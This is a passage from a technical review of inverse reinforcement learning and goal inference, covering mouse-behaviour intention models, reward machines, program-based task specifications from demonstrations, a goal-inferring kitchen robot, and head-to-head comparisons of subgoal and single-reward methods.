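Sheng and colleagues chose three intentions for the labyrinth. Scores kept improving up to the sixth intention, but the gains shrank from 0.11 for the third to 0.02 for the sixth, which they describe as a plateau from four onwards. They also chose three because the task has two obvious aims, water and home, with exploration as a third, and because SWIRL's main results use three. For the robot arm they chose four, because with five or more the segments became very short and hard to name. The network's access to the current action could also account for some of the steady improvement, since extra intentions give it more ways to match that action.

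Ke and colleagues tried two to five modes on the mice and found that three fitted best. Zhu and colleagues tried one to four and chose two, using the Bayesian information criterion, which subtracts a penalty for every extra parameter. They may disagree because of the data as well as the criterion. According to Ke and colleagues, the earlier studies used selected, stereotyped trips of only about 20 steps, in which exploration would be less likely to appear.

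Zhu and colleagues also applied their method to existing recordings of nine mice choosing between two water spouts, only one of which gave water at any time. The criterion supported either two or three intentions, and they chose three because it made more biological sense. They defend setting the number by hand because it lets researchers decide how finely to divide behaviour. That is sensible for describing behaviour, but it would be wrong to report the result as the number of things a mouse wants, because it partly reflects the level of detail the researchers chose.

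### Are "water" and "explore" findings?

The programs produce numbered modes, and the researchers name them afterwards. Of these names, "water" has the best support. Ke and colleagues did not tell their program where the port was, yet its segments in this mode consistently ended there. Zhu and colleagues also analysed mice that were not thirsty and found two modes, lingering in the labyrinth and returning to the entrance, but none for seeking water. Changing the animals' thirst changed the modes as expected, which is stronger evidence than a good fit.

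The return to the entrance is harder to name. Ke and colleagues call it "home", which describes where the mice went. Zhu and colleagues call a similar mode "tired", although nothing in the recordings measures fatigue. A mouse might also go home for shelter. The entrance is also at the central junction, so some mice were only passing through.

"Explore" is the weakest of the three labels. In PRISM's version, the mode has no main target and no strongly preferred actions in most places, so it may just collect behaviour that the other two modes fail to explain. In SWIRL's version, the explore mode's reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.7 for arriving at the water port from elsewhere, 1.0 for leaving it and 0.4 for staying there. The animal seems to keep some interest in water in this mode, or at least in checking the port.

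A reward function with a separate value for every place and action can reproduce any stationary policy. A good predictive score for PRISM or hierarchical inverse Q-learning therefore shows that a few policies and a switching rule describe the behaviour well, but not that the mice were maximising the inferred rewards. Moving the water port, for example, could provide better evidence of what the mice wanted. If they learned the new location and the mode labelled "water" shifted to it, that label would be much easier to defend.

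### Combining components instead of switching

All the switching models assume that one intention is responsible for each action, even when they are unsure which. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, drop this assumption. A mouse can walk and sniff at the same time, and grooming its side may combine the movements of grooming and turning. Their method builds Q-values from a shared set of components, called motifs:

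$$Q_t(s,a) = \sum_i u_i(t)\, \phi_i(s,a)$$

The motifs φ_i stay the same, and the weights u_i(t) can change smoothly over time or differ between tasks. This resembles dynamic IRL, but the program learns the motifs from how actions change the state, before it fits any preferences. Several motifs can be active at once, and the program doesn't have to place boundaries between segments.

Wang and colleagues tested this on recordings of freely moving mice, using the positions of eight body parts as the state. The motif weights predicted human observers' labels for the behaviour better than the output of three other methods did, including a widely used one that assigns a single label to each moment. In one clip, a mouse moved forward while sniffing, and two motifs were active together.

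The approach also helped analyse drawings by monkeys that reused practised strokes to draw new figures. After training on the practised strokes and figures, the program matched 86.9% of the strokes in the new figures to familiar ones, compared with 90.3% for a method that used human labels.

These tests mostly concern how animals move, where blending seems natural. In the labyrinth, Wang and colleagues used an existing algorithm to divide the trajectories into seeking water, seeking home and exploring, and then fitted a separate set of motif weights to each. Most motifs mattered mainly for one of the three. We would expect this if the mice pursued fairly distinct aims, but the test could not show whether they changed aims abruptly, because the researchers had divided the trajectories beforehand.

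## Goals written as automata, task specifications and programs

A model that switches between reward functions can learn that someone usually fetches a key and then goes to a door. But it cannot distinguish an order that the task requires from one that the person just happened to follow. It also cannot express that either of two keys would do, or that the person must keep a cup level all the way. A single target state cannot express these things either. Some researchers therefore describe goals with finite automata, formal task languages and ordinary programs.

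### A reward function with a memory

A reward machine is a reward function that keeps track of how far a task has got. Its memory is a small set of nodes, one of which is current at any time. A labelling function L gives every state of the environment a label, such as "key", "door" or "other". When the agent arrives in a new state, the current node and the state's label determine the next node and the reward:

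$$u_{t+1} = \delta(u_t, L(s_{t+1})), \qquad r_t = \rho(u_t, L(s_{t+1}))$$

The errand "get the key, then open the door" needs three nodes:

| Current node | Arriving at the key | Arriving at the door | Arriving anywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key yet | Move to "has key", reward 0 | Stay, reward 0 | Stay, reward 0 |
| Has key | Stay, reward 0 | Move to "done", reward 1 | Stay, reward 0 |
| Done | Stay, reward 0 | Stay, reward 0 | Stay, reward 0 |

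Other goals need only a different table. If either of two keys is enough, the labels for both keys lead to the same node. If the person must never step in lava, the label "lava" leads to a node with no exit and no rewards. For an endless patrol, the nodes form a loop.

Pairing every state with every node produces an ordinary MDP, called the product, whose reward depends only on the current pair and the next state. A designer could do this for the office errand by recording its stages in the state, but the aim here is to infer the stages from behaviour.

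Suppose a corridor has five squares, with the key at the west end and the door at the east end. The person starts in the middle and steps west or east. The reward comes on the move that reaches the door, so with γ = 0.9 a reward on the sixth move is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.59. The Q-values in the middle square depend on whether the person has the key:

| Action in the middle square | Without the key | With the key |
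|---|---|---|
| Step west | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Step east | 0.48 | 0.90 |

### Searching for the machine behind the behaviour

Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer reward machines with the same softmax likelihood as other Bayesian IRL methods, but each recorded action comes with the labels the person had met by then. The program runs each candidate machine on those labels to find the current node, then looks up the action's Q-value in the product of the environment and the machine.

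The difficulty is the number of candidates. With three nodes, three labels and two possible rewards, every entry in the key errand's table has six possible values, so there are 6⁹, or about ten million, tables. Averaging several machines would not make sense either, so Topper and colleagues look for the single best one by simulated annealing. The program starts with a random machine, changes some entries at random, and accepts the new machine R₂ in place of the old one R₁ with probability:

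$$\min\left(1,\; \left(\frac{P(D \mid R_2)}{P(D \mid R_1)}\right)^{1/T} \frac{P(R_2)}{P(R_1)}\right)$$

D is the recorded behaviour. The temperature T starts high and then falls. While it is high, the program can accept many changes for the worse. The prior favours machines that mostly stay in the same node and give no reward. With the paper's settings, each extra reward or change of node in the key errand divides a machine's prior probability by three.

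The rationality parameter β has to be high. With β = 1, the six-move walk to the key and then the door has a probability of 0.023 under the correct machine, hardly more than the 0.016 it would have if the person chose each move by tossing a coin. With β = 50, the value Topper and colleagues used, the probability is 0.97. But a high β makes slightly wrong machines score far worse than the correct one, so the search gets stuck more easily. The temperature compensates for this by reducing the weight of each recorded action. It never fell below 50 in these tests, so even at the end each action had at most a fiftieth of its full weight.

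The researchers tried the method on three small grids. They ran the search three times on each grid, kept the best machine, and trained an agent on it.

| Task | Recorded episodes | Demonstrator's average reward | Trained agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge, avoiding lava and drying off after getting wet | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bring coffee to the office without hitting decorations | 100 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
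| The same, with weak coffee worth 1 and strong coffee worth 2 | 300 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The agent could beat the demonstrator because the demonstrator made random mistakes. These scores show that the inferred machines led to good behaviour, but not that they matched the true machines. The program was also given the labels, the number of nodes and the possible rewards in advance. Topper and colleagues did not test against the closest existing method, because it would have had to compare trillions of pairs of candidates.

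### Machines that behaviour cannot tell apart

Taking the labels as given assumes a lot, since they already mark the key and the door as places that matter. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) infers the labels along with the nodes. If someone in the middle of the corridor tends to go west after one history and east after another, a stationary reward cannot explain the difference, so the two histories must have led to different nodes. The program passes pairs of histories like these to a solver for logical constraints, which finds every combination of labels and transitions that leads the two histories in each pair to different nodes.

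Shehab and colleagues call two machines policy-equivalent if they lead to the same action probabilities after every history in a given environment. No amount of behaviour in that environment can distinguish such machines. This is least troubling when the machines differ only in the names of their parts. For example, when a robot patrolled four rooms in order on a 4 × 4 grid, the solver found 36 solutions that differed only in the numbering of their nodes and labels.

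Other cases matter more, such as when the key lies on the only route to the door. Anyone heading for the door picks it up on the way, so "get the key, then open the door" and "go to the door" produce the same behaviour. Shehab and colleagues look for the machine with the fewest nodes, which in this case leaves out the key. If the key were in a side room of another building, a robot using this machine there would go to the locked door without it.

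The rewards can be ambiguous too, because potential shaping works on the product as it does on any MDP. The paper infers only the nodes and labels and leaves the rewards to existing IRL methods. With γ = 0.9, suppose the "has key" node has a potential of 1. Picking up the key now gives a reward of 0.9, every further step with it gives −0.1, and opening the door gives 0. The person behaves exactly as before, although these rewards seem to describe someone who likes picking up keys and dislikes carrying them.

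Shehab and colleagues also prove that histories of |S|u² steps are enough if the environment has |S| states and the machine has at most u nodes. When the true machine and a candidate run side by side, there are at most |S|u² combinations of a state and two nodes. A longer history must repeat one of these combinations, and the steps between the repeats can be cut without changing where either machine ends up. For the patrol, a limit of four nodes gives 256 steps, but in practice nine were enough.

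Even nine steps produced 382,000 histories and 414 million pairs of histories that had to be distinguished. The researchers therefore developed a version that asks about pairs on which about half of the remaining candidates disagree, so that one answer may eliminate half of them. In the better of two settings, this version narrowed the candidates for the patrol to the 36 equivalent solutions in 96.6% of 30 trials by a depth of 13 steps. Random questions still left 378 candidates on average.

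Despite the paper's title, a few trajectories are not enough, because the method assumes the observer knows the probability of every action after every history it considers. Shehab and colleagues suggest estimating these probabilities from recordings but did not test this. They describe the work as a foundation rather than a finished tool.

### Learning what the steps of a task mean

*Learning Rational Subgoals from Demonstrations and Instructions* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2023) pairs each recorded demonstration with a short formal description of the task, such as "collect-wood then craft-boat". The descriptions can join steps with "then", "or" and "and", where "and" allows either order. They don't define "collect-wood" or mark where it happens in the recording, so the program learns a classifier for each term, a neural network that estimates the probability that a given state satisfies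 the term.

To score an action, the program computes J, the lowest cost of taking that action and then finishing the task. It then applies the softmax formula, with −J in place of the Q-value, to get the action's rationality, Rat(s, v, a), where v is the current subgoal.

In the corridor, a person without the key needs six moves in total if they go west first and eight if they go east first. With a penalty of 1 per move and β = 1, a step west is e² (about 7.4) times as probable as a step east.

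J covers the whole remaining task, whereas in the switching models the agent plans as if the current reward would last forever. Under J, someone whose task is "mine gold, then craft a boat" may therefore pick up wood on the way to the gold without appearing to make a mistake.

The program then has to decide where each subgoal ends. A recording of 100 steps with five subgoals has about 3.8 million possible sets of boundaries, but dynamic programming needs a table of only 500 entries. Let F(i, v) be the best score for the recording from step i onwards if v is the current subgoal. In outline:

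$$F(i,v) = \max \begin{cases} \log \text{Rat}(s_i,v,a_i) + F(i+1,v) & \text{continue with } v \\ \log G_v(s_i) + \log\big(1-G_w(s_i)\big) + F(i,w) & \text{switch to } w \end{cases}$$

G_v(s) is the classifier's probability that state s satisfies v, and w can be any subgoal that the description allows next. Switching scores well only if the state satisfies the old subgoal but not yet the new one. The program fills in the table from the end of the recording, uses it to find the best boundaries, and adjusts the classifiers to raise the score. It also trains the classifiers so that the correct description scores higher than randomly chosen ones.

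Luo and colleagues tested the method in a crafting game and a simulated playroom, with 400 recordings of each task. Given new combinations of familiar steps, it completed 97.8% of tasks in the game and 78.2% in the playroom, while a maximum-entropy IRL method completed 1.8% and 9.6%. The form of the goals explains only part of this gap, because Luo and colleagues' method received the descriptions as ready-made automata and searched for a plan in each new situation, while the IRL method had to interpret the text with a neural network and choose actions by reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues' method also cannot use recordings without descriptions.

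### Programs as explanations

*Rational Inverse Reasoning*, which appeared in 2025 and in a revised version in 2026, does without descriptions. A vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text, looks at one to three demonstrations and proposes short Python programs that might explain them. Each program takes a list of the objects in a scene and returns a task specification built from three constructors:

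- **Achieve** makes a set of conditions true together, such as the spatula and the brush both being in the pot.
- **Sequence** completes several specifications in a fixed order.
- **Constrain** completes a specification while keeping some condition true throughout, such as holding a mug upright.

The program can also count, sort and make choices before it returns the specification, so a program for "put the utensils in the pot in order of size" also works in a kitchen with different utensils. One of the test tasks, which no fixed list of subgoals could express, was to move the circles to the top right if there was a triangle, and otherwise to move the boxes there.

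The search for an explanation has five steps:

1. Reconstruct the objects and their positions from the video.
2. Have the vision-language model propose several programs.
3. Reject any program whose specification the demonstrations do not satisfy.
4. Use a planner to score how rational the demonstrations would be under each remaining program.
5. Show the scores and failures to the vision-language model, ask for better programs, and return to step 3.

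The scoring in step 4 compares the demonstrated plan with other plans that would have met the same specification. The planner tries each plan N times with different grasps, positions and movements, and summarises the costs c₁ to c_N as:

$$F = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{-\beta c_j}\,\mathbf{1}_j\right)$$

The term 1_j is 1 if attempt j works and 0 if it fails. A plan's probability then falls exponentially as F increases. Suppose one plan has a cost of 4 and always works, while another has a cost of 3 but works only once in ten attempts. With β = 1, F is 4 for the reliable plan and 5.3 for the risky one, so the model predicts that people will prefer the reliable plan.

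The score also favours more specific programs. Suppose one in twenty ordinary ways of putting down a mug would land it on the coaster, and one in ten of those would keep it upright throughout. If the demonstrator did both, a program that requires both makes the demonstration about 200 times more probable than one that only requires putting the mug down. This helps the method find constraints that the demonstrator met without extra effort, but it can also turn a coincidence into a rule. If the mug's handle happened to point at the window, a program that required this would also score higher. More demonstrations help, because step 3 rejects the rule as soon as one of them breaks it.

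Step 3 is as strict as the likelihood for ordered lists of subgoals. If someone carries a mug towards the coaster but never puts it down there, the method cannot infer that they meant to. It can, though, handle someone who first puts the mug in the wrong place and then moves it to the coaster.

### Tests of the programs

The researchers first used 35 tasks in which people moved coloured shapes around a flat tabletop. The comparison method used the same vision-language model to propose and revise programs, but without scores from the planner. The results table shows how often the programs produced correct behaviour in new scenes.

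| Tasks | Demonstrations | With planner scores | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 spatial tasks | 1 | 30% | 19% |
| 25 spatial tasks | 3 | 59% | 22% |
| 10 tasks with conditions, counting or ordering | 3 | 24% | 14% |

Without the planner's scores, the two extra demonstrations hardly helped. The 23 people whose answers counted also often failed to describe the task correctly, and they did worse after one demonstration than the full method did after three.

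The researchers then taught a robot arm four long sorting and tidying tasks, with three trials per task. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* reports success rates of 42% with one demonstration and 57% with three, which are 34 and 28 percentage points higher than planning by the vision-language model alone. The method found the right program for three of the four tasks, and the alternatives found it for none.

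These gains come from only four tasks and were measured on plans in digital reconstructions of new scenes, because the physical robot sometimes missed or dropped objects. The paper elsewhere gives a 10% success rate for three demonstrations without planner scores, which would make the gain 47 points. The 28-point gain may be relative to a stronger alternative, since one that left the reconstructed scene out of the model's instructions did better.

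### Asking what someone wants for dinner

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes BALI, a system for a robot that takes turns with a cook, who can also answer questions. The cook starts with a vague request, such as "I want a sweet, healthy breakfast", and begins to fetch ingredients. After each action, a language model updates a list of dishes the cook might be making and scores how well each one fits. The robot then plans a few steps ahead and picks an action that would help with the likely dishes.

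The robot asks a question if it is uncertain enough to justify the interruption. If p(g) is the probability of dish g, n is the number of dishes on the list and C is the cost of interrupting, the rule is:

$$-\sum_g p(g)\log p(g) > C \log n$$

C is highest just after a question and then falls. With four equally likely dishes, the left side equals log 4, so the robot asks whenever C is below 1. If one dish has a probability of 85% and the others have 5% each, the robot asks only when C is below 0.42. To choose a question, the robot estimates how much each one would reduce its uncertainty. "Warm or chilled?" is useful if two of the four dishes are warm, because either answer leaves only two possible dishes.

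Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated meals based on 30 recipes, without giving the robot the list of recipes.

| Method | Correct dish ranked first | Unnecessary robot actions per meal |
|---|---|---|
| Larger language model alone | 45% | 11.4 |
| Actions only | 50% | 11.8 |
| Dialogue only | 57% | 13.4 |
| BALI without questions | 58% | 4.9 |
| BALI with questions, smaller model | 75% | 4.1 |
| BALI with questions, larger model | 79% | 3.1 |

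Combining actions with language greatly reduced the number of unnecessary actions. But without asking questions, BALI identified the dish barely more often than the dialogue method did. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from asking the cook questions, only about two per meal. Some of the other figures are hard to reconcile. The paper puts the last wrong guess 6 to 7% of the way through the meal, which would imply an accuracy well above 79%.

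The simulated cooks made no mistakes and never changed their minds. Three real trials with members of the research group went less smoothly. In one, the robot started blending before it had fetched everything for a smoothie. In another, it asked whether the cook would use the pan or the bowl and correctly inferred that the cook was making a salad, but then poured in oil that the cook did not want. Each decision took 12 to 14 seconds.

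### Knowledge from a pretrained model

In most earlier methods, a researcher wrote down the possible goals or a rule for generating them. BNIRL used the states the demonstrator visited, and the warehouse model used 63 lists of items. Nobody could list everything a person might do in a kitchen. A pretrained model can generate a few likely goals for each new scene, and it encodes roughly what people usually want.

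A vision-language model can also supply the rules of the environment. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) use one to turn a description of a situation into a formal model of the environment and the agent's possible goals. A Bayesian inverse planner then infers the goal. They reused the maze of doors, keys and gems and showed people the same animations under different rules. In one animation, the agent walked towards a blue key near gem B. When each key opened one door, people thought gem B was the most likely goal. When a key could open every door of its colour, they thought gem A was almost as likely as gem B, and the program gave a similar result.

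Across nine sets of judgements, the program's answers correlated with people's at between 0.74 and 0.87. When the researchers removed the planner and asked the same vision-language model to draw conclusions from its own formal model, the correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model, ranged from 0.33 to 0.81 without a planner and slightly beat the full program on three of the nine sets. Today's models are stronger than o3, so a separate planner may now help less.

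However, the planner's conclusions can only be as accurate as the model it receives. Ying and colleagues had the vision-language model try again until its code ran, but code that runs can still describe the wrong rules. If the code had left out the rule about reusing keys, the planner would have favoured gem B with no sign of an error.

The right goal may also be missing from the list. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* compares programs only with one another, so their weights always add up to 1. If one wrong program gives the demonstration a probability of one in a billion and another gives it one in a hundred billion, the first receives a weight of 99%. Feedback from the planner can prompt better suggestions, but the vision-language model still has to generate them. A default explanation, like the person with no preference in the office example, could serve as a safeguard. If it received the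 most weight, the system could ask for help instead of acting.

The model's assumptions can also replace the person's wishes. In one of the robot's tidying tasks, the vision-language model first proposed sorting fruit into a bowl and then utensils into a cup. It then added a rule that the utensils must stand upright, which it justified as common sense and likely to raise the score. The demonstrations were consistent with the rule but may not have been the reason for it. If the person had put a fork in upside down, step 3 would have rejected the rule. When the demonstrations leave a question open, the model relies on its assumptions about a normal household, which are most likely to be wrong for people with unusual habits.

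This risk is greater in BALI, where language models both propose the dishes and judge how well they fit, so the same misconception can affect both steps. Ghose and colleagues acknowledge that this scoring is variable and opaque. Programs are easier to check because someone who reads "keep the utensils upright" can delete the line if it is wrong, which would be much harder with a table of rewards.

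## Subgoals and single reward functions tested against each other

Few studies have compared subgoal and single-reward methods on the same data, and the main comparisons come from researchers developing a subgoal method. Their tests are still informative because some involved tasks that suit a single reward function.

### When one reward function is correct

In one of their tests on the 20 × 20 grid, Michini and How gave the demonstrator a single stationary reward. It was a weighted sum of six features with randomly chosen weights, and each feature was the distance from the current square to some fixed square. The demonstrator made five walks of 15 moves from the same starting point and always chose the best move. The single reward matched the assumption behind the three competing methods (apprenticeship learning, maximum margin planning and Bayesian IRL) but not BNIRL's model.

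BNIRL, apprenticeship learning and maximum margin planning all reached the same minimum number of wrong actions within 20 iterations, while Bayesian IRL needed about 100.

This task was not especially hard for a subgoal method, though. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent is patient enough that it will usually head for the highest-scoring square and stay there. A subgoal on that square, or further along the route to it, leads to many of the same moves. The researchers also counted errors only on the recorded actions, so the test doesn't show which method would predict best from a new starting point.

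The average run-times differed more:

| Method | Start-up | Each iteration |
|---|---|---|
| BNIRL | 15.3 s | 0.21 s |
| Apprenticeship learning | 0.42 s | 1.65 s |
| Maximum margin planning | 0.41 s | 1.16 s |
| Bayesian IRL | 0.56 s | 3.27 s |

BNIRL starts slowly because it solves all its MDPs (at most 75 here) in advance, but this makes its iterations fast. At these speeds, BNIRL catches up with apprenticeship learning after about 10 iterations and with maximum margin planning after about 16. A hundred iterations of Bayesian IRL take about five and a half minutes, and 20 iterations of BNIRL take less than 20 seconds.

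These times are only a rough guide, since nobody had optimised the programs. The researchers also picked a task on which BNIRL and apprenticeship learning would take about the same time overall. A longer recording with visits to many new squares would increase BNIRL's start-up time and could make it slower than apprenticeship learning.

### The loop task

The loop task reversed the conditions. The demonstrator went from its starting square to three others and back, five times. The features were the distances to these four squares. BNIRL performed almost exactly as before, but the three single-reward methods did not converge.

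As in the office, no set of scores for squares can make a loop better than standing still. Moves on the grid sometimes failed, but that does little to change this.

However, a reward function that scores moves rather than places can reproduce a loop that never crosses itself, and none of the three competitors used one. The test is therefore strong evidence against scoring places, but much weaker evidence against flexible rewards in general. When Šošić and colleagues discuss their robot's circuit past several markers, they limit their claim to IRL methods with a single state-based reward, which they say fail completely.

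### Sparse and dense rewards

Šošić and colleagues also ran a broader comparison in random 100-state environments like those in their test with queries. In each environment they gave random rewards to some states and left the others at zero. Changing the number of rewarded states let them test anything from a few clear goals to a reward spread across the whole environment.

The same kind of simulated expert produced ten-step trajectories. The learning programs received only the states the expert visited, and each program then produced a policy. The researchers measured how much value each policy lost compared with the optimal policy, averaged over 100 runs.

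They compared six methods:

- ddBNIRL-S, which uses distances between states while it infers the subgoals.
- BNIRL in its original form.
- An extended BNIRL, which infers the subgoals first and then gives each state the subgoal of the nearest recorded action.
- Apprenticeship learning.
- Maximum-entropy IRL.
- Bayesian policy recognition, which learns a policy without inferring any goals or rewards.

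With few rewarded states, all three subgoal methods clearly beat the other three, even with very little data. With many rewarded states, both versions of BNIRL performed much worse. ddBNIRL-S still had the lowest loss, although its assumption about the expert was now false.

The gap between ddBNIRL-S and the extended BNIRL suggests that using distances during inference works better than using them afterwards. The rescaled Q-values may also have contributed to the gap.

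The dense environments had no small set of goals to find. ddBNIRL-S did well there because subgoals can be a convenient way to represent a policy, whether or not the agent has them in mind. Someone who wants a robot to copy a task may not care whether the inferred subgoals match the demonstrator's own. But a low loss in this test does not show that the program has found a person's goals.

Neither of these studies tested a neural reward function. Adversarial IRL and guided cost learning existed by 2018, but Šošić and colleagues did not include them. On a problem with only 100 states, a network would have had little advantage over a table. The results therefore do not show how subgoal methods compare with modern neural IRL on large problems with plenty of data.

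### What each approach can express

A separate subgoal for every state can reproduce any deterministic policy if each action has only one possible outcome. Šošić and colleagues make the same claim for optimal policies in general, but they omit a rigorous proof, and the claim can fail when outcomes are uncertain.

Suppose a traveller would be equally happy at either of two cafés and has a choice of three buses. The first bus reaches café A with probability 0.6 and otherwise breaks down, and the second does the same for café B. The third always arrives, but is equally likely to go to either café. The traveller should take the third bus, but if only one café were the goal, the bus that goes only to that café would be better. No single goal location therefore makes the third bus the best choice, whereas a reward of 1 at both cafés does, as does one of Michini and How's feature subgoals that covers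 every café.

Rewards on states and actions can also reproduce any deterministic stationary policy. They can reproduce an errand with ordered steps too, if the state records progress. Topper and colleagues point out that most IRL methods are designed to learn rewards that depend only on the current state, so someone has to add this record or use a method that infers it.

Both approaches can therefore describe a very wide range of behaviour. The important practical difference is how much data and computation they need, and this depends on which one has the shorter description.

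Specifying four subgoals on a grid of 400 squares takes about 35 bits of information, or 8.6 bits for each subgoal. One choice among nine actions provides at most 3.2 bits, so an observer needs at least 11 recorded actions. The real number is higher, because many squares lie in the same direction and the observer must also work out which actions served which subgoal. But it is still small compared with the number of entries in a full table of rewards, which is 1,600 with four stages of progress. A short recording leaves most of those entries undetermined unless the prior constrains them.

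Other preferences are shorter to describe with a reward function than with subgoals. A person who dislikes noise may take a winding route through a large building. One weight on noise and one on distance could explain the whole route and predict the person's route through another building. A subgoal method might need a subgoal at every bend, and those subgoals would be useless in another building.

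### Avoidance and trade-offs

Subgoals on single states also express avoidance poorly, as the example of noise shows. If someone takes a detour through a quiet corridor to reach the kitchen, BNIRL has to either treat the detour as a mistake or put a subgoal in the corridor.

One solution is to infer constraints as well as goals. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that some requirements, such as a self-driving car not hitting pedestrians, are more naturally expressed as hard constraints than as penalties in a reward function. The method starts with a description of the task and calculates how much more probable the demonstrations would be with an extra constraint.

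For example, suppose we expect 30% of routes to the kitchen to pass through a server room, but none of ten recorded routes do. A rule against entering the server room excludes those routes and makes each of the others 1/0.7 times as probable. The ten recordings together are then about 35 times as probable as they would be without the rule.

Park, Noseworthy and colleagues (2019), in *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined this idea with BNIRL. In their method, each segment has a subgoal and may also have constraints. A constraint requires some feature f of the state to stay close to its average value in that segment, f̂:

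$$|f(s) - \hat f| \le \zeta$$

The researchers choose the tolerance ζ. The program removes every move that would break a constraint, rescales the probabilities of the remaining outcomes and computes the Q-values in this restricted environment. It then uses Gibbs sampling to infer the segments, subgoals and constraints together.

The main test was a simulated robot task in which a clamp had to pass along a pipe without touching it. Each method learned from one demonstration on a straight pipe and then tried pipes of other shapes from 100 starting positions. A separate program turned the learned goals, rewards or constraints into smooth movements.

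| Method | Straight | 90° bend | 180° bend | Several bends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward designed by hand | 100 | 100 | 16 | 0 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 99 | 100 | 39 | 0 |
| BNIRL | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subgoals with constraints | 100 | 100 | 97–98 | 95–98 |

The single reward function did much better than plain subgoals on the 90° bend. Its features included the clamp's progress along the pipe and alignment with the pipe's centre, which still apply when the pipe bends. Extra subgoals did not help BNIRL, because points along a straight pipe don't specify how to follow a curve.

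Constraints made the largest difference on the harder pipes. Even the hand-designed reward failed there, so IRL inferring the wrong reward was probably not the only problem. Penalties may have been a poor way to guide the movement program through a tight space.

Park and colleagues also tested a neural method, deep maximum-entropy IRL, on a simpler task. The agent had to follow a semicircular path round an obstacle at a steady distance. Both the neural method and ordinary maximum-entropy IRL followed the demonstrated path much less closely than the method with constraints. But each had only one demonstration, which Park and colleagues accept may explain the result, so the test is weak evidence about networks trained on hundreds of recordings.

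Constraints have their own problems. To save computation, the program gives each segment either all the constraints that fit its data or none of them. If someone carries a cup across a flat room, its height hardly changes, so the program might infer that the height matters. The researchers also helped the program by choosing features that were likely to matter, including alignment with the pipe.

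A hard constraint also cannot express a trade-off. For example, a person might have a choice between a noisy route of six moves, three of them through noisy squares, and a quiet route of ten moves. If every move carries a penalty of 1 and a noisy square adds a penalty of w, choosing the quiet route implies that 3w > 4. Building work later lengthens the quiet route to 16 moves and the person takes the noisy one, which implies that 3w < 10. If neither choice was a mistake, w is between 1.3 and 3.3, and the observer can predict that this person would accept two noisy squares to save eight moves. A rule against noisy squares would wrongly predict the quiet route after the building work, and a subgoal in the quiet corridor would not explain why the person stopped going there.

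### A detour round a wall

Another objection is that subgoal methods may mistake a means for an end. For example, an assistant might keep fetching keys after the person has the gem. A wall can lead to the same mistake.

Suppose an office has two rows of five squares, separated by a wall whose only gap is at the east end. The desk is at the west end of the southern row, and the kitchen is directly across the wall from it. A person walks four squares east, one north through the gap and four west to the kitchen.

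Two observers see this walk, but only one has the wall on their map. Both assume that the person can try to move north, south, east or west, and that a move that shortens the remaining route is nine times as probable as one that doesn't. They compare the explanation that the person's only goal was the kitchen with the explanation that the person first wanted to reach the square in front of the gap.

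| | Kitchen only | Gap, then kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the walk if the map shows the wall | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Probability of the walk if the map omits the wall | 0.0000015 | 0.045 |

An observer who knows about the wall does not need the extra subgoal to explain the route, so the choice between the two explanations depends only on BNIRL's priors. With η = 1 and equal prior probabilities for the ten squares on the route, these priors favour the single goal by 2,800 to 1.

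The other observer sees someone who could apparently have stepped straight into the kitchen but walked away from it four times. The extra subgoal makes this walk about 30,000 times as probable, which outweighs the priors. The observer concludes, with odds of about 11 to 1, that the person wanted something near the gap.

Now the firm removes the wall. The first observer correctly predicts that the person will step north into the kitchen. The second observer, despite now having a correct map of the office, predicts another nine-move walk past the old gap. A robot that had learned the errand from this observer would make the same pointless detour.

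A flexible reward function does not avoid the mistake. If the map omits the wall, the function can explain the walk by a dislike of stepping north anywhere except at the east end. This dislike would remain after the firm removed the wall, so the program would still predict the long route. If the map includes the wall, a high reward for the kitchen is enough to explain the walk and to predict the direct route once the wall is gone. But if the program learns a separate reward for every move, it cannot learn from the old recordings how much the person would like a step north that the wall used to block.

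So the false subgoal comes more from the map than from the use of subgoals. Skalse and Abate's theorems on wrong transition probabilities already gave reason to expect this kind of error. They also cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that a wrong assumption about which choices a person has can sometimes be catastrophic for reward inference. In the office, the second observer wrongly believed that the person had chosen not to go north.

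Even with a correct map, an observer can't be sure whether someone has a subgoal, as with the key on the only route to a door. While the wall stands, someone who wants to collect their post near the gap takes the same route as someone who only wants the kitchen. Watching the person after the wall has gone would help. If they still go past the old gap, the second observer's calculation becomes the right one. Skalse and Abate mention a related result by Cao and colleagues (2021), that observing someone in several environments can make their reward less ambiguous.

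### Giving demonstrations to a language model

Subgoals may also be useful for presenting a demonstration to another program. Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026) tested this in *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* with an AI agent that edits Google Slides presentations. The agent used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 and received a task description and, in most conditions, a recording of how to do the task.

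The recording was either a flat list of actions or the same actions grouped under headings such as "Open text box tool". A program grouped the actions by fixed rules, such as starting a new group when the user moved to another part of the screen. The agent attempted each task three times and passed if it succeeded at least twice.

| Task description | No demonstration | Flat list | Grouped by subgoal |
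|---|---|---|---|
| Vague (43 tasks) | 76.7% | 86.0% | 90.7% |

On another 42 tasks with precise descriptions, demonstrations did not help in any format. This makes sense, because the agent already knew what to do.

The paper's title says that hierarchical structure beats flat lists, but the evidence is thin. The statistically significant result compares grouped demonstrations with no demonstration. Grouped demonstrations produced 39 passes and flat ones 37. If the two formats were equally good, a split of two tasks to none in favour of either one would happen by chance half the time.

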